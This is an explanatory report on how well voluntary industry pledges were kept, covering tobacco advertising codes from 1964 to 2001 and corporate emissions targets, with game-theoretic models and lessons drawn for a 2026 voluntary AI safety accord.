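# Voluntary industry pledges on climate, tobacco and antibiotics: what was kept, what was not, and what it implies for AI safety commitments

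## What a voluntary pledge is and how to tell whether it was kept

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a firm or an industry to limit its conduct beyond what the law requires. Cigarette makers have made such promises about their advertising since the 1960s. Large companies, banks, oil producers, drug makers, farmers and restaurant chains have since made them about greenhouse gases and antibiotics. Cigarette advertising leads people, many of them teenagers, to start smoking, which causes cancer, heart disease and lung disease. Greenhouse gases trap heat in the atmosphere, which raises sea levels and worsens heatwaves, droughts and floods. Routinely giving livestock antibiotics favours bacteria that survive the drugs, and these bacteria can spread to people and cause infections that are harder to treat.

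Governments now also use voluntary pledges for artificial intelligence. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of its terms as "police yourselves". In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to aim for a board-level review of their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The White House has also considered giving the accord legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Sixty years of pledges in other industries provide some evidence of how far such promises can be relied on.

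### Four forms of pledge

Pledges differ mainly in how large a part the government plays. That part is smallest when a single firm picks the goal and the deadline and announces the result itself. For example, the British retailer Marks & Spencer said it intended to become carbon neutral by 2012.

An industry code is a set of rules that competing firms write for themselves and agree to follow. The best-known example is Responsible Care, which the Canadian chemical industry started in 1984. By the late 1990s, 38 national trade associations had adopted it. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, a report for the OECD, found that most codes set qualitative goals and made no provision for monitoring, reporting or sanctions. The report classes codes and single-firm targets together as "unilateral commitments", but they are worth distinguishing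 because only a code ties competitors to one another.

In a negotiated agreement, firms and a regulator bargain over the goal, and the regulator usually offers in return to hold off legislating. The European Commission struck such agreements with European, Japanese and Korean car makers over the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. In a public programme, an agency writes the standard and each firm decides whether to accept it. Firms that join may get technical help, good publicity or a logo. The United States has favoured public programmes. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) cites a survey that counted 31 of them there, against nine unilateral agreements and two negotiated ones.

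### Why firms promise, and why rivals cheat

A profit-seeking firm might take part because its customers care, or might start to. Buse, Tanaka and Hawkes (2017), in *Healthy people and healthy profits?*, list motives including higher sales, avoiding boycotts and standing out from competitors who do not take part. Regulators sometimes reward participation too. Innes and Sam (2008) describe a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme whose members could report less often and got more flexible air permits. Firms may also use a pledge, or a weak law, to pre-empt stricter regulation. Finally, a code can help firms coordinate when each would willingly give something up if its rivals did too.

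That last motive also creates a problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two firms sell the same product and promise to stop advertising it to teenagers. If both keep the promise, each saves on advertising that would mostly have cancelled out the other's, and each earns 10 a year. If one cheats, it takes the other's customers. In each cell, the first number is Firm A's annual profit and the second is Firm B's.

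| | B holds back | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 3, 13 |
| A cheats | 13, 3 | 6, 6 |

A and B each earn more in that year by cheating, whatever the other does. So both cheat and earn 6, though both would have preferred 10.

The promise can hold if the firms deal with each other year after year and cheating is detected soon enough. Suppose each firm values next year's profit at 80% of this year's, and responds to cheating by cheating permanently. Holding back forever is then worth 50 in today's terms. Cheating is worth only 37 if the rival spots it after one year, and 47 if it stays hidden for three. If it stays hidden for four years, it is worth slightly more than 50, and the promise collapses. The honest firm would see its profits fall but might not know why. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a much richer model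 in which two AI developers share the risk of a disaster if they outrun safety research. Mutual restraint can survive in that model without any government when the risk is high enough, but it gets harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its internal progress from its rival.

A backstop is a law, or a credible threat of one, that takes effect if the voluntary effort falls short. Suppose the law would leave each firm with 4. If a single breach is sure to trigger it at once, cheating yields 4 instead of 13, and restraint is clearly better. If the law passes only with probability *p* after a breach, a cheat can expect 13 − 9*p*, and restraint is at least as good only when *p* is at least one third. Legislators can also react only to breaches that are discovered. If the probability of discovery is *d*, the cheat expects 13 − 9*dp*. Even if a law is certain to follow discovery, when only one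 breach in four is discovered, cheating yields 10.75, which is more than the 10 from restraint. Because the two probabilities multiply, a strict law cannot make up for the absence of anyone able to check. This is why verification matters so much, meaning checks by someone other than the pledging firm, with access to data that the firm does not control.

Even under a perfect threat, a firm that expects its rival to cheat has no reason to hold back, because it expects the law to come regardless. Firms therefore have to trust each other's intentions, and talking seems to help. Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010), in *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, ran laboratory experiments in which the regulator threatened polluters with a tax, and found that both the severity of the tax and the chance to communicate were critical to the outcome.

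The example also assumes that a breach by either firm triggers the penalty for both. Real threats often depend on the industry's total instead, so one firm can make up for another. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, work through a case with two identical firms, each emitting 10 units and earning $100. The regulator wants total emissions cut from 20 to 16 and will otherwise impose a tax of $4 a unit, which would leave each firm with $64. If both cut to 8, each earns $96. But if one firm knows the other will make up the shortfall, it does better to cut nothing and keep its $100. The other then cuts to 6 and earns $84, which is still more than the $64 it would earn under the tax. The industry meets the target and avoids the tax, but an outcome in which both firms cut is not stable. In their general model, with many firms, a sub-group makes the cuts while the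 rest free-ride.

An industry can therefore keep a pledge that many of its members ignore. Participation also depends on how much the pledge demands. When Dawson and Segerson tighten the target to 12 units, a lone participant would have to cut to 2 units and would earn $36, no better than under the tax. A third stable outcome then appears, in which nobody takes part.

### Pledges made under threat of a law

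Segerson and Miceli modelled agreements that polluters enter because they face the threat of legislation, first in the working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and then in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A firm compares the cost of the pledge with the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that the law passes. If the law would cost it 100 and has an even chance of passing, the firm will accept any pledge that costs up to 50. The regulator gets less than the law would have delivered, but gets it for certain and without a legislative fight.

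Firms can also act before anyone negotiates. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that if firms clean up enough on their own, consumers who want a law will gain too little from it to justify the cost of organising a campaign. Using membership of conservation groups as an indirect measure of the threat of regulation, they also found that firms reduced their toxic releases as membership rose.

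Such agreements can give the public cleaner air and spare it a political battle, but Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, could not rule out that some leave society worse off. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, show one way this can happen. In their model, the firm first cuts pollution on its own, then bargains with the regulator, who turns to the legislature only if the talks fail. The crucial assumption is that the regulator can raise the chance of a law by putting effort into it.

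Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of abatement is worth 20 to the public and that *q* units cost the firm *q*². The best level is then 10 units, which the law would require and which gives society a net gain of 100. Achieving a probability *p* of passing the law costs the regulator 100*p*². Without a pledge, the regulator does best to aim for a probability of 0.5. The firm then faces an expected cost of 50 and will agree to at most about 7 units, which gives society a net gain of about 91. Now suppose the firm cuts 4 units before the talks begin. Society already has a net gain of 64, so a law would add only 36, and the regulator does best to aim for a probability of 0.18. The firm's expected cost falls to about 31, so it will agree to at most a little under 6 units, and society's net gain is about 80. By volunteering early, the firm saves about 19 and reduces society's net gain by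 about 11.

Whether this warning applies generally depends on the order of moves and on the regulator's powers. If the regulator can only legislate and not negotiate, the same 4 units raise society's expected gain from 25 to 67. Fleckinger and Glachant also find that the harm disappears if the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not whether it passes. They note that a 2003 model by Lyon and Maxwell, in which the legislature acts before the talks, gives the opposite result to theirs. A pledge therefore does harm when it reduces the urgency of a law that had a real chance of passing and that someone was willing to push for.

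There is some evidence of this outside the models. Buse and colleagues describe a study of cigarette warning labels, which found that countries that had avoided voluntary labelling deals with the tobacco industry in the early 1990s were more likely to adopt the stronger labels of the later international treaty. The deals may have delayed stronger labelling laws. Or the industry may have got its deals where it was already strong enough to block such laws, and the comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations.

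Often, however, firms have no law to pre-empt. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, which an alliance of some 1,400 lobbies helped defeat by the summer. The climate plan that followed in October relied on subsidies and public programmes, and one environmentalist complained that it came "with no prospect of hammers or sticks". The plan aimed to return US greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the country missed that goal. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that governments often turn to such programmes because they lack the authority for anything stronger, and that firms join for the modest help on offer. Johnson & Johnson, for example, got case studies, software and a telephone hotline.

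### Judging the result

Judging a voluntary pledge means asking what the firm or industry promised, who could check, what would follow if it failed, and what happened. Börkey and Lévêque's comparison of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, in Canada and France shows how much the answers can differ between countries. The Canadian industry faced boycotts and the threat of new legislation after a run of chemical disasters, and it adopted six codes of practice. From 1993, teams of four, including two people from outside the industry, assessed the plants. The association could expel a company, though by 1998 it had never done so, and a breach could count against a company in court. The French industry signed up in 1990, with no recent accident and no new law in prospect. Its codes were only recommendations, firms reported on themselves, and expulsion was the sole penalty. Börkey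 and Lévêque expected little effect in France, and early monitoring data seemed to support this. What happened in Canada is hard to establish, because the assessors checked whether plants had adopted the codes but did not measure their emissions.

A pledge can have one or more of five outcomes. It is *kept* if the firm met it in substance, and *kept on paper* if the firm met it only by its own accounting. It is *diluted* if the firm weakened it before the deadline, *abandoned* if the firm dropped it, and *replaced by law* if a binding rule superseded it. Some pledges go through several of these in turn. Replacement by law is not necessarily a failure, because a pledge can make a rule easier to introduce as well as obstruct one.

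None of the five shows whether the pledge made a difference. That depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the pledge. A firm can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway, and Börkey and Lévêque suspected that many industry codes mainly advertised "no regrets" measures, investments that save enough energy or raw material to pay for themselves. Even real improvement is hard to credit to one cause. Average salt intake in Britain fell from 9.5 to 8.1 grams a day between 2001 and 2011 while food companies voluntarily reformulated their products, but there were also public campaigns and better labels in those years.

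Comparing firms that pledged with firms that did not can easily mislead. Buse and colleagues cite an evaluation of Canadian food companies that had promised to advertise healthier products to children. Companies in the scheme ran more food promotions than those outside it, and for foods higher in fat, sugar and salt. This reflects very badly on their conduct, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the promise, because the heaviest advertisers may have had the most reason to join. Statistical studies of voluntary programmes have to correct for differences in who joins before their results mean much.

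Pre-emption also makes a pledge harder to judge. If a pledge stopped a law, it should be compared with that law, but nobody can observe how strict the law would have been or whether anyone would have enforced it. In the example above, a pledge of 4 units is better than nothing but worse than the 7 the regulator could otherwise have bargained for, even if the firm delivers all 4.

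## Tobacco advertising codes, from 1964 to the international standards of 2001

In 1964 nine American cigarette makers agreed on common rules for their advertising. A government agency was preparing to regulate them, but their own advertising had also created a problem. *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966), a master's thesis on the agreement, traces that problem to the 1930s, when companies discovered that hinting at health sold more cigarettes than any other theme. By 1950 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, had brought proceedings against four of the five largest companies, but while it pursued one, the others kept using the theme.

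The health claims backfired once scientists linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1950 Viceroy, one of the first filter brands, used a magazine article on the harms of cigarettes to advertise its own smoke as better for health, and rivals made their own claims in response. By 1953 the cancer research was headline news, and the advertisements kept reminding smokers of it. Cigarette consumption in July 1953 was 11% lower than a year earlier. The president of a tobacco warehouse association complained that "outlandish medical claims" were frightening the public. Each company gained by suggesting that its brand was safer, and together they were scaring people off smoking. As in the two-firm example above, all of them stood to gain from a rule against such claims, but none would follow it alone.

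### The Cigarette Advertising Code

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report linking smoking to lung cancer and heart disease. The FTC then proposed to prohibit words or pictures suggesting that smoking is good for health and, from January 1965, to require a health warning on every pack and in every advertisement. Both draft warnings stated that smoking can lead to death (Sherman 2021, *Cigarette Ads Are Banned from Broadcast Media*). The FTC's hearings opened in mid-March, and about six weeks later the companies announced their Code. That May, TIME described the Code as a clear attempt to forestall or at least soften the FTC's controls. The companies had started discussing a code before the Surgeon General's report, but only after discreetly checking that the Justice Department would not treat it as illegal collusion.

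Most of the Code's rules left a good deal of room, as its text shows.

| Subject | What the companies agreed not to do | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts and publications | Advertise in those "directed primarily" to people under 21, or in the breaks next to such programmes | Advertise in general programmes, however many teenagers watched |
| Schools and colleges | Advertise in campus media, or give out samples on campus | Advertise in newspapers and magazines that students read |
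| Models | Show smokers who were, or looked, under 25 | Show attractive, healthy smokers, without crediting smoking for their looks |
| Sport and celebrity | Show well-known athletes smoking, or use testimonials from athletes and entertainers | Show smoking during ordinary recreation |
| Social appeal | Present smoking as essential to success, distinction or sexual attraction | Show successful and attractive people smoking |
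| Health | Make health claims without approved evidence or an approved disclaimer | Mention a filter, unless the administrator judged this a health claim |

The enforcement provisions were much stronger. Companies had to submit advertisements to an administrator for approval before using them. The administrator could not work for a tobacco manufacturer or own shares in one, and his decisions were final. He could demand documents, publicise a violation and, after a hearing, charge the company up to $100,000. The companies gave the job to Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey. Because he saw advertisements in advance, a company that remained subject to the Code had little chance of hiding a breach.

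The penalties were weaker. The industry spent about $200 million a year on general advertising, an average of about $22 million for each of the nine companies, and the maximum penalty was less than half a percent of that average. Only the administrator could bring a claim, so a health charity that spotted a violation could not sue under the Code. The Code also set no penalty for leaving.

### How the Code lost its force

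The pressure on the companies eased quickly. A chain of tobacco shops in Chicago lost 10% of its cigarette sales in the week after the Surgeon General's report, but sales were back to normal four weeks later, according to U.S. News & World Report's *Smoking Scare What's Happened to It* (1965). National shipments rose from 29 billion cigarettes in February 1964 to 44 billion in April, almost 5% more than the previous April, according to TIME's *Tobacco*. The companies still had not named an administrator.

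Congress then removed much of the regulatory threat. In 1965 it required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" and overruled the FTC's plan for warnings in advertisements. EBSCO, a reference publisher, describes the law as a compromise between health advocates and the industry. The companies had meant the Code to persuade Congress that they could regulate themselves and the FTC was getting in the way. Congress gave them much of what they wanted, but the industry had other means of influence, so it is hard to tell how much the Code contributed.

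Lorillard resigned from the Code in March 1966, days after the FTC reversed its policy on tar and nicotine figures. The FTC had kept these figures out of cigarette advertising since 1960, and the Code allowed them only on conditions that Meyner controlled, such as proof that the figure mattered to health or a disclaimer that it did not. On 25 March the FTC told companies that factual figures would be acceptable. FTC staff later explained in a National Cancer Institute volume that the agency wanted consumers to be able to compare brands. Lorillard was reportedly preparing to compete on tar. Meyner refused to accept the change, but in May American Tobacco began printing the figures on its Carlton packs and advertising them in newspapers.

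The timing suggests that Lorillard left because the Code had begun to deprive it of a selling point, and it lost nothing by leaving. The defection was unusual because the Code was by then stricter than the regulator, and a company that left gave smokers information that the regulator wanted them to have.

In *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, Richards, Tye and Fischer (1996) compared the Code's main provisions with the industry's advertising since 1964 and concluded that companies had regularly violated those provisions in letter and in spirit. The industry had also quietly dismantled the Code's administration and enforcement soon after adopting it, and left them out altogether when it revised the text in 1990. It nevertheless kept citing the Code to local, state and federal authorities as a reason not to regulate. A historical review of this kind can establish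 that violations occurred and that enforcement stopped, but not what share of advertisements complied or what companies would have published without a code.

The tobacco companies' own documents, many of which became public through lawsuits, prove an interest in teenagers that the companies publicly denied. *Key Principles of Tobacco Promotion and Rationales for Regulation*, a chapter in a 2008 monograph from the US National Cancer Institute, quotes a Philip Morris researcher who wrote in 1981 that "today's teenager is tomorrow's potential regular customer". His report tracked smokers as young as 12. Market research for Lorillard's Newport brand described the high school student as "the base of our business". The documents do not prove that any particular advertisement broke a rule.

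In the late 1980s R. J. Reynolds began advertising Camel with a cartoon camel, Joe Camel. The 1964 Code had required "fictitious persons" in drawings to look at least 25, but it was unclear whether this rule covered a cartoon animal. An administrator with final authority could have decided, but by then there was none. The FTC did not bring a complaint until 1997.

Pontius examined cigarette advertising from 1950 to 1965 and concluded that the Code had failed to change the main thrust of the advertising, though his study covered only about the first year of the Code. *TIME* had expected the Marlboro men and the couples strolling hand in hand to disappear, but the trade magazine *Advertising Age* later ranked the Marlboro Man as the top advertising icon of the century. The Code also did not limit how much companies spent. By 1991 they were spending $4.6 billion on advertising and promotion,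 according to the Institute of Medicine's *Growing up Tobacco Free* (1994). Prices had risen roughly fourfold since 1964, and the 1991 figure may cover more kinds of promotion, but these factors are unlikely to explain so large an increase.

The best evidence of a real change in conduct is that companies stopped advertising in college newspapers and handing out samples to students. But they had already stopped when they announced the Code, so it mostly recorded an earlier decision, though it may have discouraged them from resuming.

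### The broadcasters' code and the law of 1970

The National Association of Broadcasters, a trade association, administered a separate code for television and radio stations. The association's staff reviewed cigarette commercials, partly to reduce their appeal to young people. In 1969 Warren Braren, who had managed the New York office responsible for these reviews, told a House of Representatives committee that the association had deliberately misled Congress and the public into thinking that the system was meaningful.

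Sherman's account of his testimony describes a system with hardly any power to check compliance. Networks and advertising agencies regularly overruled the staff on what the standards meant. The staff saw only the commercials that agencies chose to submit. Some cigarette companies had never subscribed to the code, and the subscribers decided for themselves which commercials needed review. This is one man's account, but he had run the office he was describing.

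The 1965 law was due to expire on 1 July 1969. That February the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, announced that it would propose a ban on cigarette commercials if Congress let the law lapse. The House passed a bill that favoured the companies. In exchange for a stronger warning on packs, it barred the states permanently, and federal agencies for six years, from regulating cigarette advertising. The bill provoked a backlash in the Senate, in the states and among private firms. *The New York Times* announced that it would require a health warning in any cigarette advertisement it printed.

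In July Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, appeared before a Senate subcommittee and offered on behalf of the manufacturers to end all television and radio advertising on 31 December if the broadcasters cooperated, and by September 1970 in any event. The offer surprised many broadcasters, who earned $225 million a year from cigarette commercials and had proposed a three-year phase-out. The manufacturers also asked for protection under antitrust law, because broadcasters might sue them for colluding to stop buying airtime. Congress then passed a statute, signed by President Nixon in April 1970, that banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971.

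The companies had good commercial reasons to accept this. Many in the industry believed that advertising moved smokers between brands without enlarging the market. If so, a ban would freeze market shares and save a lot of money. It would also reduce the antismoking messages that broadcasters had to air free to balance the commercials. In the two-firm example, this is the move from 6 each to 10 each. A private agreement to do the same would have exposed the companies to lawsuits and to cheating by rivals, and the statute protected them from both.

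Smoking did not fall in the short run. Americans smoked 554 billion cigarettes in 1972, 3% more than in 1971. Within a month of the ban, magazines were carrying more than twice as many pages of cigarette advertising as a year earlier. Liggett & Myers, Philip Morris and R. J. Reynolds sponsored motor races with names such as the "Marlboro Championship", and advertisers placed displays where the television cameras would catch them. This let them associate cigarettes with sport without showing an athlete smoking. The rise in consumption does not prove that commercials had been harmless, because the number of Americans aged 25 to 44, who smoked a large share of all cigarettes, was growing, and antismoking messages had become much rarer.

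Advertising money shifted in the same way after the companies accepted a binding contract. In 1998 the major manufacturers signed a settlement with the attorneys general of 46 states that restricted youth-oriented advertising and ended cigarette billboards. *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China*, which compares marketing rules in four countries, reports that US tobacco advertising spending then rose by 22.3% in 1999, to $8.24 billion, with newspaper spending up 73% and direct mail spending up 64%. The states could enforce the settlement in court, so the companies could not quietly drop it as they had dropped enforcement of the Code, but a contract or statute restrains advertising only in the places it covers.

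### Agreements in other countries

Britain relied on negotiated agreements for about three decades. Cigarette commercials ended on British television in 1965, and sales then fell before recovering to record levels. From 1971 ministers and manufacturers negotiated a series of agreements, none legally binding, that put health warnings on packs and later covered other advertising and sports sponsorship.

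Sponsorship was valuable to the companies. *Bringing you the best*, a history of cricket sponsorship by the cigarette maker John Player between 1969 and 1986, describes a market research report for John Player's parent company, Imperial Tobacco. In 1956 the researchers recommended that advertising recruit smokers aged roughly 15 to 23 and show sports figures and other healthy people smoking. That advice predates the agreements by fifteen years, so it is only weak evidence of what Imperial wanted from cricket. Still, sponsoring a popular sport could serve the same purpose after the commercials had ended.

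The companies later told the British government that they had changed, but in 2000 the House of Commons Health Committee was unconvinced. It concluded that they had tried to undermine the scientific consensus until their position looked ridiculous. *Trust Us*, a report by Hammond and Rowell for two antismoking groups, quotes the passage. Parliament replaced the agreements with the Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Act of 2002, which ended most tobacco advertising the following year. The agreements had put warnings on packs without a law, which was a real gain, though a law might have come sooner without them.

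In Belgium, too, manufacturers agreed with the health minister in 1971 to print warnings and stop appealing directly to young people, but the agreement was not binding, and the country banned tobacco advertising in 1997. Molineaux and Lonchampt (2025), in *Self-regulation*, a report for the Swiss campaign group OxySuisse, add that the industry and its allies still won delays and exemptions. In West Germany, a senior industry figure explained at a meeting in 1969 that manufacturers would give up television advertising if pressure for a law became too great, according to an internal British American Tobacco (BAT) memo described in *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising there. The government banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1974, which was much less than the industry had feared.

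Internal documents from Lebanon and India show managers using codes to head off laws. In 1995 an industry official in Dubai proposed a code listing all the "marketing freedoms" that governments had not already prohibited. Companies could show the code to governments as a sign of responsibility. In 2000, while Lebanese officials were discussing an advertising ban, the companies planned to list the practices they were willing to give up, preferably voluntarily, and hoped this would "put the matter to bed" for many years, according to *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon*.

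In India the industry promoted its own code before the health ministry introduced a bill in December 1994, and it also held a workshop with advertisers' associations to promote self-regulation. *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s* recounts that it then rejected a code from the Advertising Standards Council of India, partly because that code banned celebrity testimonials. American manufacturers had accepted such a ban thirty years earlier, and R. J. Reynolds, one of the nine companies behind the 1964 Code, had advised on the Indian industry's own code. This is fairly strong evidence that the companies conceded little more than each government's threat required.

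### Project Cerberus and the 2001 standards

In the late 1990s the World Health Organization (WHO) began work on its first public health treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. BAT, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco International responded with a plan they called Project Cerberus. *Project Cerberus* (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2008) describes how the companies worked between 1999 and 2001 on a global voluntary code, to be overseen by an independent audit body, as an alternative to the treaty. Tobacco Tactics, a website that tracks the industry's lobbying, presents the audited code as BAT's fallback in case governments would not accept a broader voluntary scheme in place of the treaty.

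The companies announced the International Tobacco Products Marketing Standards in September 2001 without the planned audit body. The standards committed the companies to avoiding marketing aimed at non-smokers, particularly the young. Without an auditor, nobody outside the companies had a right to check whether a campaign in a given country complied.

WHO and antismoking groups attacked the standards at once. Before the companies had published them, Myers (2001), in *Tobacco Companies' 'International Marketing Standards' Represent Another Cynical Effort*, predicted that they would change nothing, just as the American code had changed nothing. WHO's *Member states need to take action against tobacco advertising* (2001) objected that the companies had no intention of evaluating the results. Both opposed the industry, and WHO had a treaty to defend. Analysts at the investment bank Credit Suisse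 First Boston, which had no such stake, wrote in a research note that WHO quoted that the companies "could be trying to counter" WHO's proposals, and that many countries already had laws stricter than the standards.

Company documents support the analysts' reading. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, reviewed more than 4,500 internal industry documents and found 1,366 relevant to the treaty. The companies quickly recognised the treaty as an "unprecedented challenge" to their business. Among other tactics, they promoted social responsibility programmes as an alternative to regulation and favoured weaker rules to delay stronger ones. Of the 119 documents the paper draws on, 84 came from BAT, so its findings are firmer for BAT than for its rivals.

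There is less evidence about how well the companies followed the standards afterwards. CorpWatch's *Absolving Your Sins and CYA*, a journalistic article on companies that break their own codes, describes tobacco marketing in Malawi that included branded musical entertainment. Such cases show that violations happened, but there was no auditor, so nobody has systematic figures on how often.

The companies still publish codes. BAT's *Responsible Marketing Principles* pledge to uphold the same standards in every market, even where local law is weaker. According to *Marketing our products responsibly*, BAT also undertakes not to engage non-smokers about combustible products, and its board's audit committee oversees compliance. BAT's *Responsible marketing* shows that in 2026 the business in each market still handled allegations of non-compliance, and regional legal heads reported any findings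 to a regional audit committee. The 1964 Code, by contrast, had promised an administrator from outside the industry. An employee who reports a problem to BAT may well get a proper response, but outsiders cannot see how often the rules are broken.

Philip Morris keeps separate codes for cigarettes and for heated tobacco. Molineaux and Lonchampt note that the company does not advertise cigarettes on social media but allows advertising for heated products there if an internal review council approves. BAT defends looser treatment of such products by arguing that smokers can switch to something less harmful only if they know about it. This is a reasonable argument for informing smokers, though a company has an obvious interest in what its own code allows. The Swiss advertising industry's complaints commission normally publishes its decisions, but an agreement with the cigarette makers exempts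 decisions about them. The commission also regularly consults the president of the cigarette makers' association as an expert.

### The industry's defence

A World Bank and WHO study found that comprehensive advertising bans measurably reduced tobacco use, according to a World Bank official whom WHO quoted in 2001. Manufacturers have long argued that advertising persuades smokers to switch brands but does not persuade anyone to start, in which case breaking an advertising code would have done little damage to public health. Consumption rose after both the British and the American broadcasting bans, which fits their claim, but the companies moved their advertising elsewhere, so neither ban tested what happens when advertising stops.

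Brand loyalty also weakens the industry's argument. Fewer than 10% of American smokers changed brand in a year, according to *Key Principles of Tobacco Promotion and Rationales for Regulation*. Most people start smoking in their teens, so a company that wants customers for decades has a strong reason to reach them when they first choose a brand. The industry could reply that 10% of such a large market is still worth competing for. Even if advertising created no new smokers, the industry could also explain why it opposed bans that might have saved it money. In a 1990 document, Philip Morris warned that without advertising and sponsorship the industry would lose most of its media and political allies.

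A code can also apply where there is no law, and can work faster than a court. The Swiss commission, for example, handles complaints free of charge for individuals. If BAT does apply its standards in countries with weak laws, people there are better off than with no standards. There is some evidence from e-cigarettes that an outside code can shape advertising. Britain's advertising code has special rules for them, and *E-Cigarette Advertising in the UK* judged that every advertisement it sampled complied with the rules against promoting tobacco or evoking a tobacco brand. Yet all ten leading brands' websites broke at least one rule of the same code, according to *Marketing claims on the websites of leading e-cigarette brands in England*. Six of them showed people under 25 using the product, which American cigarette makers had promised in 1964 not to do. This is probably because publishers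 and broadcasters check the advertisements they carry, whereas a company controls its own website.

Across these cases, the voluntary changes most likely to have been real were the withdrawal from American campuses and the warnings on British and Belgian packs. Anyone could check them by looking at a student newspaper or a cigarette pack. The vaguer rules on glamour, success and youthful appeal required interpretation, and they had the least effect.

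### What the tobacco treaty tells governments

WHO's member states adopted the Framework Convention in 2003. It requires the countries that join to ban tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship as far as their constitutions allow, and Article 5.3 requires them to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. Under guidelines from 2008, governments should not accept, support or endorse a voluntary code that the industry drafts and offers as a substitute for enforceable measures. Companies may still hold themselves to a higher standard, but governments should not forgo a law in exchange for a code, which is the deal the companies had sought since 1964.

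The treaty is binding, and its parties adopted the guidelines by consensus, as *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* notes, but the guidelines are recommendations. The United States and Switzerland signed the treaty but had not ratified it by 2025. A handbook from a tobacco-control centre, GGTC (2025), collects measures that governments have formally adopted to implement Article 5.3. Even in New Zealand, which is a party to the treaty, members of parliament regularly repeated the industry's arguments when they defended the government's repeal of a package of tobacco restrictions, according to *Looking back and planning ahead*, a 2025 study.

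## Corporate emissions targets and the net-zero alliances

Corporate climate targets usually contain a number and a year, so they should be easier to check than the vaguest tobacco rules, on glamour and success, which were the hardest to check. If a company promises to cut its emissions by 25% between 2010 and 2020, by 2021 it has either done so or not. In practice, though, the company calculates its own emissions and can stop mentioning the target.

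### What companies promise and who checks

Net zero means that people remove at least as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as they add to it. Many companies and governments aim to reach it by 2050, in line with the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. For a company, net zero normally means cutting emissions deeply and removing whatever is left, though many also plan to buy offsets, which are credits for emissions avoided or removed elsewhere.

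Companies sort their emissions into three scopes. For a car maker, Scope 1 is what it emits directly, for example by burning gas in its factories. Scope 2 is what power stations emit to generate the electricity it buys. Scope 3 is the rest of the chain, from the steelworks that supply it to the petrol its customers burn. The same percentage target can mean very different cuts depending on which scopes it covers. Suppose an oil company emits 10 million tonnes under Scopes 1 and 2, and its customers emit 90 million tonnes by burning its products. Halving Scopes 1 and 2 would cut the total by only 5%. For a bank, Scope 3 includes the emissions of the companies it finances.

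Targets can also be absolute or relative to output. A car maker that cuts its emissions per car by 20% but makes 50% more cars emits 20% more in total.

Two organisations do most of the checking. CDP, a non-profit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends companies a yearly questionnaire about their emissions, targets and progress, and relies on their answers. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which CDP helped to found, judges whether a proposed target is ambitious enough for the Paris goals. By the end of 2022, 3,904 companies had set targets and SBTi had approved those of 1,859. Approval comes at the start, so it shows that a target would be large enough if the company met it. NewClimate Institute, a German research group, argues that the system rewards ambitious targets more than action and barely examines whether companies meet them.

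### What happened to the targets for 2020

The best evidence on whether companies met their targets comes from Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, which used CDP data to follow 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Together these companies directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases that year, about 5% of the world total. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

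| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release on the outcome | Received media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

A company "disappeared" if it had reported a 2020 target and then stopped reporting on it without having met it. The pandemic explains few of these disappearances, because only 15% of the companies stopped reporting in 2020. Some had probably switched to more ambitious targets. For example, the Finnish airline Finnair stopped mentioning its 2020 target and adopted two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

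Many others avoided reporting a failure. Judging by the emissions they reported for 2020, 63.2% of the disappeared companies with absolute targets would have missed them. If the same share held for all 320 disappeared companies, about 200 more would have missed their targets, and the failure rate would rise from 8.5% to about 28%. Most companies would still have met their targets, but more than two thirds of the failures would have gone unreported.

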